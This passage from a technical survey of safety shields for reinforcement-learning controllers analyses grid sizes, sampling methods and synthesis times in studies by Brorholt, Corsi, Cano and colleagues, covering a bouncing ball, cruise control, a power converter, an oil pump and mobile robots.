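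Corsi and colleagues also point out that many rules of interest say only that some condition must always hold, so they need no memory and their automata stay small. Published studies are limited evidence that this is typical, because researchers choose their own rules and seldom publish a learning experiment for which they could not build the shield. An agent that had to meet several independent deadlines at once would be a harder test, but none of these studies includes one.

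## The bouncing ball: how fine the grid must be

Since 2022, researchers at Aalborg University have worked on a problem in which a player must keep a ball bouncing. The rule needs no memory, so any difficulty must come from the environment model or the solver. The ball's state is only two numbers, height and velocity, but their grids have had up to 3.6 million cells.

### The ball and its shield

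Every 0.1 seconds, the player chooses whether to hit the ball from above. A hit only has an effect when the ball is at least 4 metres above the ground. If the ball is falling at less than 4 m/s, the hit brings it up to that speed. If the ball is rising, the hit drives it back down at 4 m/s plus at least 90% of the speed it had. The ball keeps between 85% and 97% of its speed each time it bounces off the ground. It counts as dead once it is within 1 cm of the ground and moving at 1 m/s or less, and this must never happen. The player loses a point for every hit.

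Once a bounce peaks below 4 metres, the player can no longer reach the ball. If the ball then loses 15% of its speed at each bounce, it stops bouncing after about ten seconds, or 100 decisions. The shield therefore has to force a hit while the ball still rises high enough. The shield that Brorholt and colleagues computed in 2023 does this in only a small area of the grid. In most other cells, either both actions are safe or neither is.

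The shield also helped agents learn to play well. Brorholt's 2022 thesis, *Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems*, which preceded the 2023 paper, compared agents after 12,000 training runs. Agents that trained under the shield used about 37 hits in two minutes and never let the ball die. Unshielded agents with the heaviest penalty for a dead ball used about 40 hits and let it die roughly six times in 1,000 runs. Adding the shield to these agents after training prevented the deaths but raised their hits to about 64. Brorholt suggests that the shield forced many of those hits at poor moments in the ball's flight.

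### Why large cells lose the ball

In free flight the ball keeps its energy, but on a grid it can appear to lose some. We can measure the energy by the height to which the ball could rise, h = p + v²/(2g), where p is its height, v its velocity and g = 9.81 m/s². Within a cell of side γ, h varies by about γ × (1 + |v|/g). The safety game records only which cell the ball is in, so at every step the environment may move the ball to the worst point of that cell.

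These losses add up over the roughly 25 decisions in a bounce to 8 metres, during which the ball's speed averages about 6 m/s. At γ = 0.02, the ball can lose 3 cm of h at each decision, or about 80 cm over the whole bounce. At γ = 0.1, it can lose about 4 metres in total, half the height of the bounce. These are upper limits, because the ball will not always start from the best point of its cell. Losses this large explain why a large cell can make a safe ball appear certain to fail.

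Brorholt observed such a threshold in a simpler problem, where a player has to cover a distance before time runs out. Grids with γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.05 left no safe action at the start. The first grid that left one had γ = 0.02 and 3,600 cells.

### Sampled and guaranteed transitions

Brorholt first tried to calculate exactly which cells the ball can reach from each cell. This worked for free flight, but when the ball might hit the ground during a step, the algebra software returned equations hundreds of lines long. Brorholt then switched to sampling from supporting points.

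In 2023, Brorholt and colleagues compared sampling with JuliaReach, a tool that computes guaranteed supersets, and ran both on their Ryzen 7 machine.

| γ | Cells | Method | Setting | Total time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 900,000 | sampling | n = 2 | 1 min 50 s | unsafe run found |
| 0.02 | 900,000 | sampling | n = 4 | 2 min 14 s | 99.9999% to 100% safe |
| 0.02 | 900,000 | sampling | n = 8 | 4 min 2 s | 99.9999% to 100% safe |
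| 0.02 | 900,000 | sampling | n = 16 | 11 min 3 s | 99.9999% to 100% safe |
| 0.01 | 3,600,000 | sampling | n = 2 | 16 min 49 s | 99.9999% to 100% safe |
| 0.01 | 3,600,000 | sampling | n = 4 | 19 min | 99.9999% to 100% safe |
| 0.01 | 3,600,000 | sampling | n = 8 | 27 min 21 s | 99.9999% to 100% safe |
| 0.01 | 3,600,000 | sampling | n = 16 | 56 min 32 s | 99.9999% to 100% safe |
| 0.01 | 3,600,000 | JuliaReach | time step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | starting state counts as unsafe |
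| 0.01 | 3,600,000 | JuliaReach | time step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | safe by construction |

Brorholt and colleagues could not show with JuliaReach that any shield exists at γ = 0.02, and they suspect that JuliaReach's estimates were too conservative. Any transitions that it adds in error add to the losses that the cells already cause. JuliaReach's guarantee therefore made each cell slower to process and required four times as many cells.

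The 41 hours cover 7.2 million combinations of a cell and an action, or about 20 milliseconds each. For each combination, JuliaReach follows a whole set of states through 100 time steps. Brorholt and colleagues point out that the ball is a favourable case for such a tool because its equations of motion are linear. Nonlinear systems would take longer.

The percentages in the table are statistical evidence about the shield, not proof. Brorholt and colleagues obtained them by letting an agent choose actions at random under each sampled shield for a million episodes. A trained agent would have been a weaker test because it may avoid danger without the shield's help. Where they saw no violation, they calculated a 99% confidence interval for the probability that an episode is safe.

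By the usual formula, a million episodes without a violation support a lower bound of about 99.9995%, the figure the same paper gives for its other models. The 99.9999% it gives for the ball would require about five times as many episodes. Even 99.9995% allows one failure in 200,000 episodes, and a ball in play for a year would go through about 263,000 two-minute episodes.

The unsafe run at n = 2 shows that sampling can miss some of the ball's movements. With two points per dimension, the program simulates only movements that start at the corners of a cell. Using more points catches most of the others. In a separate test with 100 million random states, sampling with n = 3 predicted more than 99% of transitions correctly for cells up to one unit wide.

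Few of the remaining errors affect the finished shield. In the thesis, Brorholt compared shields made with 16 and 256 points per cell and found that they permitted different actions in 88 of 520,000 cells. The 256-point shield was stricter. Brorholt and colleagues suggest that small gaps do little harm because the cells already include movements that the real ball cannot make, and this extra caution often compensates for a missed transition.

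### Where the 19 minutes go

Comparing the table's rows gives a rough idea of how much of the time went into simulation. Each cell contains n² supporting points, so simulation time should be proportional to n². Everything else should take about the same time whatever n is. If a is the fixed part in seconds and b the time per unit of n², the total is a + b × n².

At γ = 0.02, the runs with n = 2 and n = 16 took 110 and 663 seconds. This gives b = (663 − 110)/(256 − 4) ≈ 2.2 and a ≈ 101. The formula then predicts 136 seconds for n = 4 and 242 for n = 8, and the measured times were 134 and 242. At γ = 0.01, the same calculation predicts the times in the two middle rows to within 4%.

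| | γ = 0.02 | γ = 0.01 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 900,000 | 3,600,000 | 4.0 |
| Simulation time per unit of n² | 2.2 s | 9.5 s | 4.3 |
| Fixed time | 101 s | 971 s | 9.6 |

The fixed time at γ = 0.01 ranges from 965 to about 1,060 seconds, depending on which two rows enter the calculation. The factor between the two grids is above nine in every case.

So simulation accounts for less than three of the 19 minutes at n = 4. The complete JuliaReach run took 130 times as long as the sampled one, but if both runs had the same fixed part, JuliaReach took nearly 900 times as long to compute the transitions.

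Simulation time rose roughly in line with the number of cells, as expected, but the fixed time rose by a factor of 9.6, more than twice as much. The finer grid may have needed twice as many sweeps, each over four times as many cells. That would multiply the fixed time by eight, which would explain most of the increase.

The program listing in Brorholt's thesis supports half of this explanation. The program computes and stores all transitions once, then repeatedly sweeps over the whole grid. Four times as many cells should therefore make each sweep take about four times as long. But neither the thesis nor the 2023 paper reports how many sweeps the ball needed, so the doubling is an inference.

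A finer grid should need more sweeps, because smaller cells let the environment take less energy from the ball at each step. A doomed ball then takes more steps to die, and the solver needs more sweeps to trace its death back to the start. This increase has a limit, since a real ball that can no longer be hit dies after about 100 decisions, whatever the grid. Memory may also play a part, because a table of several million transitions no longer fits into the processor's fast cache. Counting the sweeps in a rerun would help to decide between these explanations, and the eight sampled runs together take less than two and a half hours.

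If the extra time comes from repeated sweeps, the backward method that Koenighofer and colleagues describe could avoid much of it, because its running time should grow roughly in proportion to the number of cells. Most of the 19 minutes may therefore be due more to the program's simplicity than to the difficulty of the game.

### Coordinates that follow the motion

Smaller cells can reduce the apparent loss of energy. In 2024, Brorholt and colleagues instead tried coordinates in which the loss does not arise, describing the ball by its energy and velocity rather than its height and velocity. In free flight the ball moves along a curve of constant energy, p = h − v²/(2g), which a square grid can only approximate with a staircase of cells. A similar problem arose in their example of a point circling a disc, where square cells led the solver to mark every state unsafe.

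A ball that is 5 metres up and rising at 4 m/s will be at 5.35 metres a tenth of a second later, rising at 3.02 m/s. On the square grid with γ = 0.02, it has moved about 17 cells in height and 49 in velocity. Its h is 5.82 metres at both times, so on the new grid it stays in the same row and only its velocity changes. The environment can still pick the worst point of a cell, but it cannot take a little more energy from the ball at every step. The row changes only when the ball bounces or the player hits it.

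The rest of the computation stays almost the same. The program picks supporting points in each new cell and converts them back into heights and velocities. It simulates the ball from there, converts the results into the new coordinates and records which cells they fall in. The solver then uses these transitions as before. When the shield is in use, it converts the ball's current state into the new coordinates and looks up the permitted actions.

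Brorholt and colleagues report that the change cut the ball's grid from 520,000 cells to 650 and the synthesis time from 19 minutes to 1.3 seconds. The transitions still come from sampling, so the new shield has no formal guarantee either.

### Two cell counts for one running time

The 19-minute run in the 2023 paper used a grid of 3.6 million cells, with γ = 0.01. The figure of 520,000 cells probably comes from a different grid, since Brorholt's thesis describes one of exactly that size for the ball, with γ = 0.02.

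The geometry supports this explanation. At γ = 0.02, 520,000 cells could cover velocities from −13 to 13 m/s and heights up to 8 metres. At γ = 0.01, the same number of cells over the same velocities would reach only 2 metres, too low for any hit to have an effect. The 2024 comparison therefore seems to combine the size of one grid with the running time of another. The code's documentation, *State-space Transformation Shielding* by AsgerHB (Brorholt's account name), refers readers to a separate notebook for the ball's ordinary grid, and the settings there should confirm or refute this.

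The thesis's grid has 520,000 cells and the 2023 paper's has 900,000, although both have γ = 0.02. As with the 2025 grid, the ranges of heights and velocities must differ. Neither height nor velocity has a natural upper limit, so Brorholt found suitable limits by trial and permitted every action outside them. In the tool that Brorholt and colleagues published in 2025, the user chooses these limits and a separate cell size for each variable.

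The mismatch affects how large the improvement looks. Compared with the grid that actually took 19 minutes, the new coordinates reduce the number of cells by a factor of about 5,500 and the time by a factor of nearly 900. Scaling down the 2023 run with γ = 0.02 and n = 4 to a grid of 520,000 cells gives an estimated synthesis time of about 77 seconds, which would make the new coordinates about 60 times faster.

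### What has to be known in advance

Brorholt and colleagues tested the idea on two further problems. In the first, a satellite must avoid obstacles by staying on its circular path or moving inwards or outwards. In the second, a cart has to keep a pole upright by pushing left or right.

| Problem | New coordinates | Cells before | Cells after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | energy and velocity | 520,000 | 650 |
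| Satellite | angle and distance from the centre | 176,400 | 27,300 |
| Cart and pole | based on a curve fitted to the edge of an unfinished shield | 900 | 400 |

For the satellite, synthesis time fell from 161 seconds to 10. The number of cells fell by a factor of 6.5, much less than for the ball. One reason may be that the new cell borders follow the satellite's path but not necessarily the edges of the obstacles, so the grid still has to be fairly fine near those edges.

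The designer needs to know something about the motion before the computation starts, such as that the ball's energy stays constant between impacts or that the satellite's path is a circle around a known point. The designer also needs a formula for the new coordinates and a way to convert them back, since the simulator works with the original variables. The reported times don't include the human effort of finding the formula. If no quantity in a system stays even roughly constant, there may be no obvious choice of new coordinates.

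The cart-and-pole example shows how a designer can proceed without this knowledge. Brorholt and colleagues started the computation on an ordinary grid, stopped it after three steps, and fitted a polynomial to the edge of the unsafe region. They then used the polynomial to define a new coordinate. This method needs an ordinary grid good enough to reveal the shape of the edge, which may be infeasible to compute in a larger problem.

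The 900 cells come from dividing the pole's angle and angular velocity into 30 intervals each. The full system also includes the position and velocity of the cart, which has a limited track. AsgerHB reports that no attempt produced a shield that keeps both the pole upright and the cart on its track, and leaves the search for suitable coordinates to future work. In the learning experiments, the shield therefore only kept the pole upright, and the agent had to learn by trial and error to keep the cart on the track.

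The documentation does not list the grids that failed. The notebook's default settings divide the cart's position and velocity into 20 intervals each. Combined with the 30 × 30 grid for the pole, they would give 360,000 cells, only a tenth of the ball's largest grid.

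## Cruise control, a power converter and an oil pump: grids of millions of cells

In 2023, Brorholt and colleagues computed shields for the bouncing ball and for three control problems, two of them from industry. Their largest grid has 7 million cells, but the shield for a grid of 1.1 million cells took four times as long to compute.

### Three control problems

In the cruise-control problem, a controlled car follows another as closely as possible without crashing into it. Either car may accelerate, keep its speed or slow down at any time, and both can reverse. If the controlled car is standing still while the car in front is close or reversing fast, the shield makes the controlled car reverse. At some larger distances, the shield lets it stand still but not accelerate. Earlier studies of this problem relied on a carefully designed safety strategy, whereas Brorholt and colleagues needed only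 a simulation model.

The second problem is a boost converter, a circuit that raises a DC voltage from 10 to 15 volts by storing energy in a coil and then releasing it. The controller decides when to switch between storing and releasing. It must keep the output within half a volt of 15 volts and should switch as seldom as possible.

In the third problem, a pump fills an oil accumulator from which a machine draws oil in a pattern that repeats every 20 seconds, with some random variation. The volume must stay between a minimum and a maximum, and keeping it low reduces wear. In the industrial system behind the problem, the machine can draw 2.5 litres per second and the pump delivers at most 2.2, so the pump has to build up a reserve before demand peaks. Once the pump is off, it must stay off for two seconds. The game therefore has to record how long the pump has been off, as the water tank's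 game records how long the valve has held its setting. The shield keeps the pump running whenever a two-second break could drain the accumulator.

### What the grids cost

Brorholt and colleagues used the same Ryzen 7 machine as for the ball. The times below again include both simulation and solving. "Start unsafe" means that the solver removed the cell where the system starts, so the grid gave no usable shield.

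| Problem | γ | Cells | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 1 | 190,000 | 1 min 50 s, start unsafe | not reported | not reported |
| Cruise control | 0.5 | 1.5 million | 13 min 16 s | 23 min 3 s | 35 min 55 s |
| Converter | 0.05 | 310,000 | 41 s | 1 min 50 s, start unsafe | 3 min 30 s, start unsafe |
| Converter | 0.02 | 1.7 million | 3 min 43 s | 8 min 59 s | 18 min 11 s |
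| Converter | 0.01 | 7.0 million | 15 min 48 s | 38 min 26 s | 1 h 19 min |
| Oil pump | 0.2 | 280,000 | 3 min 7 s, start unsafe | not reported | not reported |
| Oil pump | 0.1 | 1.1 million | 32 min 15 s | 1 h 37 min | 5 h 23 min |

Every shield in the table went through a million episodes of random actions without a violation, as the ball's shield had. Even the slowest run took far less time than the 41 hours JuliaReach took on the ball.

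For cruise control, Brorholt and colleagues also measured how much an agent gains from training under the shield. They scored agents by accumulated distance to the car in front, where lower is better. An agent trained without a shield for 12,000 episodes scored 11,371 when the shield was added afterwards and replaced each unsafe action with a random safe one. Choosing the replacements to minimize the distance lowered the score by only 5%, to 10,768, and made the shield intervene more often. An agent trained under the shield from the start scored 6,912.

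### Why the pump took longest

The pump's grid has less than a sixth as many cells as the converter's largest, but its computation times are long. Brorholt and colleagues attribute this to the pump having the most dimensions. The program tries n values in each dimension, so each extra dimension multiplies the number of supporting points in a cell by n. The program can also treat a random quantity as an extra dimension. The number of simulations is then cells × actions × nᵈ, where d is the number of sampled dimensions, including random ones.

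The 2023 paper does not give d for any of the three models, but the times allow an estimate. As with the ball, the total time should be a fixed part plus a part proportional to nᵈ. For each candidate d, the times at n = 2 and n = 4 determine both parts, and the formula then predicts the time at n = 3. The table shows how far each prediction is from the measured time.

| Grid | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 4 | d = 5 |
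|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, γ = 0.5 | −1.5% | −9% | −16% | −22% |
| Converter, γ = 0.01 | +10% | −3% | −14% | −24% |
| Oil pump, γ = 0.1 | +58% | +35% | +14% | −3% |

The converter's times are consistent with three sampled dimensions and the pump's with five. Five is plausible for the pump because its model has to include the volume, the position in the 20-second cycle, the pump's setting, the time since it switched off and the random variation in demand.

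With n = 4, each combination of cell and action needs 4³ = 64 simulations for the converter and 4⁵ = 1,024 for the pump. Both systems have two actions, so the converter needs about 0.9 billion simulations in total and the pump 2.25 billion, 2.5 times as many. The pump's total time was 4.1 times as long, so each of its simulations must have taken somewhat longer. With n = 5, the pump would take almost 16 hours by the same formula.

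In both fits, the fixed part, which includes solving the game, takes less than a tenth of the time at n = 4. Computing transitions therefore took most of the time, and the solver was not the obstacle.

Cruise control fits this account less well. Halving γ multiplied the number of cells by eight, so the grid must divide three variables, but the computation times grew more like n² than n³. The program may vary only two of the variables within a cell, or some of its work may grow more slowly than the number of simulations. Brorholt and colleagues published their code, so anyone could check by counting the simulations. Rerunning all 17 computations in the table would take less than 12 hours on a machine like theirs.

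### A shield from an incomplete game

For the converter at γ = 0.05, using two supporting points per dimension produced a shield in 41 seconds, but using three or four produced none, even though more points should represent the circuit more accurately. Brorholt and colleagues do not discuss this result, but it follows from how the program builds the game.

Suppose one action can take the circuit from a cell to any of nine cells in a 3 × 3 block. With n = 2, the program simulates only from the cell's four corners, so at least five of the nine transitions will be missing from the game. With n = 3 or n = 4, it also simulates from points between the corners. If it spaces the random values in the same way, the game then contains every transition found with n = 2 and usually more. Each additional transition gives the environment another move, so the winning region can shrink but cannot grow. At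 γ = 0.05, the transitions missing with n = 2 included moves with which the environment wins.

The environment would also win the complete game on this grid, because that game includes every simulated transition, all of which can really occur. Brorholt and colleagues prove that a shield from the complete game is safe. At γ = 0.05 the complete game has no shield for the starting state, so their proof cannot cover the shield found at n = 2.

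That shield may still be safe in practice, since it had no violations in a million episodes. As with the ball, an overly conservative grid may have made up for the missing transitions. But this is not reliable, because the ball's shield at γ = 0.02 and n = 2 failed the test.

A negative result at n = 2 is therefore more reliable than a positive one. If no shield covers the starting state with the fewest transitions, adding points cannot change that, and only a different grid can help. This may be why Brorholt and colleagues did not report larger n for the coarse cruise-control and pump grids. A shield found at n = 2 needs checking with more points. That check took less than two minutes for the converter at γ = 0.05, but more than an hour and a half for the pump at γ = 0.1.

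### Uppaal Coshy

For these experiments, Brorholt and colleagues had to write the sampling procedure by hand for each model. In 2025, they automated this step in Uppaal Coshy, an extension of the modelling and verification program Uppaal. The user writes a single query that gives the safety rule and the grid. *Syntax of Controller Synthesis*, part of Uppaal's documentation, gives the example of a water tank with five operating modes and a water level divided into 24 intervals, which makes 120 cells.

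The 2023 program used the same cell width for every continuous variable it divided, so it had to divide volts and amperes equally finely. In Coshy, each variable has its own number of intervals. Suppose one variable ranges over 20 units and needs cells 0.1 wide, and another ranges over 2 units and needs cells 0.01 wide. A common width of 0.01 gives 2,000 × 200 = 400,000 cells, while separate widths give 200 × 200 = 40,000.

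The user can also leave variables out of the grid, and Coshy then starts each simulation with their values from the model's initial state. This does no harm for a counter that only measures performance. But if the user left out the time since the oil pump went off, every simulation might start with a pump that is free to switch on again. The shield could then allow the pump to stop just before a peak in demand.

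Coshy requires limits for each continuous variable, and by default it reports an error if a simulation leaves the grid. The user can instead declare everything outside the grid safe or unsafe, or have Coshy determine this by testing sample states there. For the ball, declaring the outside unsafe gives a stricter shield, which forbids a hit when the ball is already moving so fast that the hit could take it off the grid.

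Coshy repeats each simulation m times with fresh random draws, whereas the 2023 program steps through the random values systematically. Coshy's developers chose repetition because they found it difficult to detect random quantities automatically in Uppaal's rich modelling language. Brorholt and colleagues tested Coshy on four models, including the race against time from Brorholt's thesis ("random walk") and a simplified water tank.

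| Model | n | m | Cells | Synthesis time | Regions after merging | Merging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 3 | 1 | 1,430,000 | 218 s | 2,972 | 53 s |
| Boost converter | 3 | 20 | 136,800 | 1,430 s | 571 | 21 s |
| Random walk | 4 | 20 | 40,000 | 82 s | 60 | 1.5 s |
| Water tank | 3 | 1 | 168 | 0.1 s | 24 | 0.1 s |

The 2025 paper does not name the machine, so these times are only roughly comparable with those from 2023. The converter's new grid has about a twelfth as many cells as the 2023 grid with γ = 0.02, but synthesis took 24 minutes, compared with nine for the older program with n = 3. The 20 repetitions are probably the main reason. Per cell, the converter also took almost 70 times as long as the ball, which has little randomness and needed only one simulation per point.

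Even with 20 repetitions, there is about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that every draw at a supporting point misses the most extreme 5% of outcomes. Other points in the cell may catch some of those outcomes, but Brorholt and colleagues acknowledge that the method can overlook unusual behaviour. Their 2023 converter shield disappeared when they used more points, on a grid with more than twice as many cells as the new one. Repeating the synthesis with larger n and m would show whether the new shield has the same weakness.

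Brorholt and colleagues tested each shield in 10,000 runs and saw no violation. They report a safety level of at least 99.47%, but this looks like a misprint for 99.947%. The usual formula gives 99.947% for 10,000 runs without a violation, and their worked example of the ball puts a matching upper limit of 0.053% on the risk. Either way, this test is much weaker than the 2023 test of a million episodes.

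### Merging cells after the game is solved

A grid-based shield stores a set of permitted actions for every cell, and neighbouring cells often have the same set. Brorholt and colleagues wrote an algorithm, CAAP (Coarsify Axis-Aligned Partitionings), to merge such cells into larger rectangular regions. For example, if the pump must be on in the two lowest rows of a 10 × 10 grid and may be on or off everywhere else, two regions can replace the 100 cells.

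CAAP starts from a cell that it has not yet assigned to a region and tries to extend it by one step in a randomly chosen dimension. The enlarged region must meet three conditions:

- All its cells permit the same actions.
- It does not overlap a region that CAAP has already finished.
- It does not cut into another rectangle in a way that leaves a remainder that is no longer rectangular.

If an extension breaks either of the first two conditions, CAAP undoes it and stops extending in that dimension. If it breaks the third, CAAP first tries to extend further in the same dimension, far enough to include the whole affected rectangle. Once no dimension is left to extend, the region is finished and CAAP moves on to another cell. Because CAAP never revisits a finished region, it may produce more regions than necessary.

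Searching a list of regions at every decision would be slow, so a second program turns the list into a decision tree. Each branching point compares one variable with a threshold, and each end point gives the permitted actions. Some thresholds cut through regions, so the tree can have more end points than the list had regions. Brorholt and colleagues call this increase negligible compared with the reduction from merging, but they report only the numbers of regions, not the sizes of the trees. Feeding the tree back into CAAP can shrink the shield further, though most of the reduction comes in the first round.

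Merging reduced the ball's shield by a factor of about 480, the converter's by 240 and the random walk's by almost 670. The smaller shields help on embedded devices with little memory. Merging does not make synthesis easier, because CAAP requires the set of actions each cell permits, which is available only after the game has been solved.

Making the game smaller requires a different grid from the start. When Brorholt and colleagues described the ball by its energy instead of its height, Coshy needed only 1,300 cells and five seconds, and CAAP then reduced the shield to 79 regions.

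## Mobile robots: changing obstacles and limits on acceleration

The shields described so far enforce rules written before synthesis began. A robot in an unfamiliar building cannot start with a complete rule, because it discovers obstacles only when it gets close to them. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, computed shields that adapt as obstacles come into view. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, extended the rule to limit how abruptly a vehicle may accelerate or brake, as well as where it may go.

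### Combining shields for single obstacles

Corsi and colleagues describe their simulated robot by two coordinates and a heading. Every 0.1 seconds, it chooses one of five speeds, from 0.4 units per second backwards to 0.4 forwards, and one of 17 turning rates. At each step, disturbances can shift it by up to 0.01 units along each axis and turn it by up to 0.02 radians. The robot sees a square extending one unit from it in each direction, and any grid cell in that square may contain an obstacle.

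With m cells, there are 2^m possible layouts. The coarsest grid has 20 × 20 = 400 cells and therefore 2⁴⁰⁰ layouts, about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰. Even a much smaller square would have too many layouts to solve. Corsi and colleagues took about a minute to solve 400 games with one obstacle each, or 0.15 seconds per game. At that rate, solving the games for all layouts of 20 cells would take almost two days, and for all layouts of 30 cells about five years.

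They therefore compute only one shield per cell in advance, as if that cell held the only obstacle. When the robot sees several occupied cells, the program keeps only the actions that the shields for all those cells permit.

These actions alone do not make a shield. Suppose a robot that cannot reverse approaches a junction where it must turn left or right, and there is an obstacle in each branch. The shield for each obstacle lets the robot enter the junction, because it can still turn into the other branch. Inside the junction, the two shields have no permitted action in common.

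The program therefore runs the fixpoint iteration again on the remaining actions, which removes the junction and every action that may lead into it. This gives the same shield as a computation from scratch on the same grid, because an action that is safe among all the obstacles is also safe with each one alone. The second run takes less time than starting from scratch because each sweep checks fewer transitions, and the iteration usually needs fewer sweeps.

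Obstacles beyond the visible square are unknown, so the shield treats a strip around the square as an obstacle. The strip is 0.3 units wide, six times the distance the robot can move along either axis in one step. After each step the square moves with the robot, and the program computes a new shield. If a newly visible obstacle leaves the new shield without a safe action, the robot keeps using the old shield until a new one has a safe action. Corsi and colleagues prove that this is safe as long as the obstacles do not move.

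### Minutes in advance, seconds at every step

Corsi and colleagues used a computer with an Intel Core Ultra 7 255U processor and 32 GB of memory. They report cell sizes but not the number of abstract states. The counts below follow from the cell sizes and include the strip around the square.

| Cell width (position, heading) | Cells | Single-obstacle shields | Building the model | Solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
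| 0.10, 0.30 | about 14,200 | 400 | 2 min 12 s | 1 min |
| 0.08, 0.25 | about 28,300 | 625 | 4 min 40 s | 2 min 35 s |
| 0.06, 0.20 | about 62,000 | 1,156 | 9 min 35 s | 9 min 25 s |

Building the model took 9 to 10 milliseconds per cell on all three grids. From the coarsest grid to the finest, the number of cells rose by a factor of 4.4, but the solving time rose by a factor of 9.4, probably because a finer grid also requires more single-obstacle shields. If both trends continued, halving every cell width on the finest grid would raise the building time to about 77 minutes and the solving time to between three and four hours, which would still be acceptable for a computation done once.

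Run-time computation is harder to accommodate. Corsi and colleagues compared their method with recomputation from scratch on 70 random navigation tasks per grid. Their updates averaged between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step. They were almost always faster than recomputation, by up to five times on the finest grid.

But a step in the model lasts only 0.1 seconds. At full speed, a robot travels 0.8 units in two seconds, most of the way to the edge of the square it could see. Stopping to wait may also be unsafe, because the disturbances can keep pushing the robot. The old shield could in principle guide the robot during the wait, since it keeps the robot inside the previous square, but Corsi and colleagues do not report testing this. For real-time use, the limit is therefore how quickly a computer can repeatedly solve a fairly small game, and a finer grid makes this harder.

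The shielded robots never collided in simulation, but they sometimes got stuck. Corsi and colleagues do not say how often this happened. They also did not test a physical robot, whose estimates of its position and surroundings would be less precise than the model assumes.

### Acceleration as a rule with memory

In the model of Cano and colleagues, a vehicle's state is only its position on a grid. Its velocity is the difference between two consecutive positions, and its acceleration is the difference between two consecutive velocities. The next two differences are called jerk and snap. With one step as the unit of time, the difference of order k is

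∂ᵏ = Σᵢ (−1)ⁱ × C(k, i) × sₜ₋ᵢ, for i from 0 to k,

where sₜ is the position at time t and C(k, i) is the binomial coefficient. For example, a vehicle at positions 0, 4, 7 and 8 has velocities 4, 3 and 1, accelerations −1 and −2, and a jerk of −1.

A limit of order k therefore involves k + 1 consecutive positions. The basic method stores all of them in each game state. The direct method stores only k, because each action the solver considers supplies the next position. Cano and colleagues prove that no method can always store fewer than k. In their example, the environment reveals a 0 or a 1, and the controller passes through k − 1 cells that are the same in both cases and must then repeat the number.

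The stored positions serve as a safety automaton, which can become very large for this kind of rule. A designer could instead include velocity and acceleration in the environment model, but this would enlarge the model, and the game would still grow because its size is the product of the automaton's size and the model's.

One benchmark instance shows how fast the game grows. The vehicle moves on a 41 × 41 grid. At each step, the controller commands a move of 0 to 4 cells to the right and 0 to 4 cells up, and the environment can change each nonzero distance by one cell. The limits are 4 for speed, 5 for acceleration and 7 for jerk.

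| Positions stored | All combinations | Possible movements | Movements within the speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,681 | 1,681 | 1,681 |
| 2 | 2.8 million | 60,516 | 28,577 |
| 3 | 4.8 billion | 2.2 million | 485,809 |
| 4 | 8.0 trillion | 78 million | 8.3 million |

The vehicle can reach at most 6 × 6 = 36 positions in one step, and at most 17 of them without breaking the speed limit, so raising the order by one multiplies the number of histories by up to 17. Enlarging the area has a much smaller effect. When Cano and colleagues lengthened another grid from 111 to 131 columns, the direct method's memory use rose only from 259 to 297 MB.

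### Which instances ran out of time

The iterative method avoids examining many histories by enforcing one limit at a time. It first finds the positions from which the vehicle can avoid a collision. It then considers only pairs whose later position passed the first stage, and keeps those from which the vehicle can also obey the speed limit. It continues with triples whose last two positions passed the second stage, and so on. Cano and colleagues prove that the final shield is the same as the direct method's.

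All three methods ran on a MacBook with an M2 processor and a 60-second timeout. The last column shows the share of starting states that the iterative method pruned before it dealt with the third, fourth and fifth derivatives.

| Instance | Highest order | Basic | Direct | Iterative | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 39.7 s, 2,420 MB | 1.92 s, 220 MB | 1.37 s, 219 MB | 0% |
| B | 3 | timeout | 3.7 s, 550 MB | 3.9 s, 566 MB | 0% |
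| C | 4 | timeout | 48.1 s, 2,465 MB | 19.1 s, 956 MB | 89.5%, 89.7% |
| D | 4 | timeout | timeout | 24.3 s, 883 MB | 89.5%, 89.7% |
| E | 4 | timeout | timeout | timeout | 0%, 0% |
| F | 5 | 52.8 s, 4,661 MB | 8.1 s, 789 MB | 2.54 s, 132 MB | 0%, 56.8%, 90.0% |
| G | 5 | 46.5 s, 4,518 MB | 5.44 s, 607 MB | 6.52 s, 614 MB | 0%, 0%, 58.7% |
| H | 5 | 4.27 s, 378 MB | 1.17 s, 114 MB | 0.30 s, 29 MB | 0%, 66.8%, 92.9% |
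| I | 5 | 20.7 s, 1,229 MB | 2.82 s, 206 MB | 1.08 s, 69 MB | 88.6%, 88.7%, 88.3% |
| J | 5 | 27.2 s, 1,776 MB | 3.29 s, 279 MB | 1.34 s, 105 MB | 85.2%, 85.4%, 84.9% |

Grid size predicts these times poorly. H has 651 positions and G has 441, and both have the same limits on speed and acceleration. But H has tighter limits on jerk and snap, and the basic method solved it eleven times faster than G.

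Some of the timeouts are weak evidence about what is feasible. C and D have the same limits, but D's grid has 541 columns and C's has 471. Scaling up C's time for the larger grid gives about 55 seconds for the direct method on D, so it probably missed the timeout narrowly.

E was harder than D. It has the same grid, but its speed limit is 6 instead of 5 and its acceleration limit is 3 instead of 2. An acceleration limit of 2 leaves at most 13 possible velocities for the next step, while a limit of 3 leaves up to 29. Four stored positions determine three velocities, so for each starting position E allows up to 35 × 29² (about 29,000) combinations of velocities, while D allows up to 26 × 13² (about 4,400).

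In E, the iterative method also pruned nothing. Cano and colleagues do not explain why, but the limits may be the reason. Suppose the vehicle in D is moving two cells right and two cells up per step. The environment can change each number by one, so any command other than two and two might change the velocity by more than the permitted 2. The controller therefore has to command the current velocity at each step, and the environment can raise it to three and three, then four and four, which breaks the speed limit. All such diagonal movements are therefore losing. In E, the controller can slow down by commanding one and one. The iterative method thus gains most when the limits on the vehicle's movement are strict.

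Cano and colleagues set no memory limit and report that no instance used too much memory before the timeout, though a longer timeout might change that. Where both methods finished, the basic one took 4 to 21 times as long as the direct one and used 3 to 11 times as much memory. These ratios suggest that the basic method would need 3 to 17 minutes and 8 to 27 GB for C, which is more memory than many laptops have. Their prototype lists every history individually, and they suggest symbolic solving as a possible improvement. The published times do not separate building the histories from solving the game, so it is unclear which part a symbolic solver would have to speed up.

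### From grid positions to a moving vehicle

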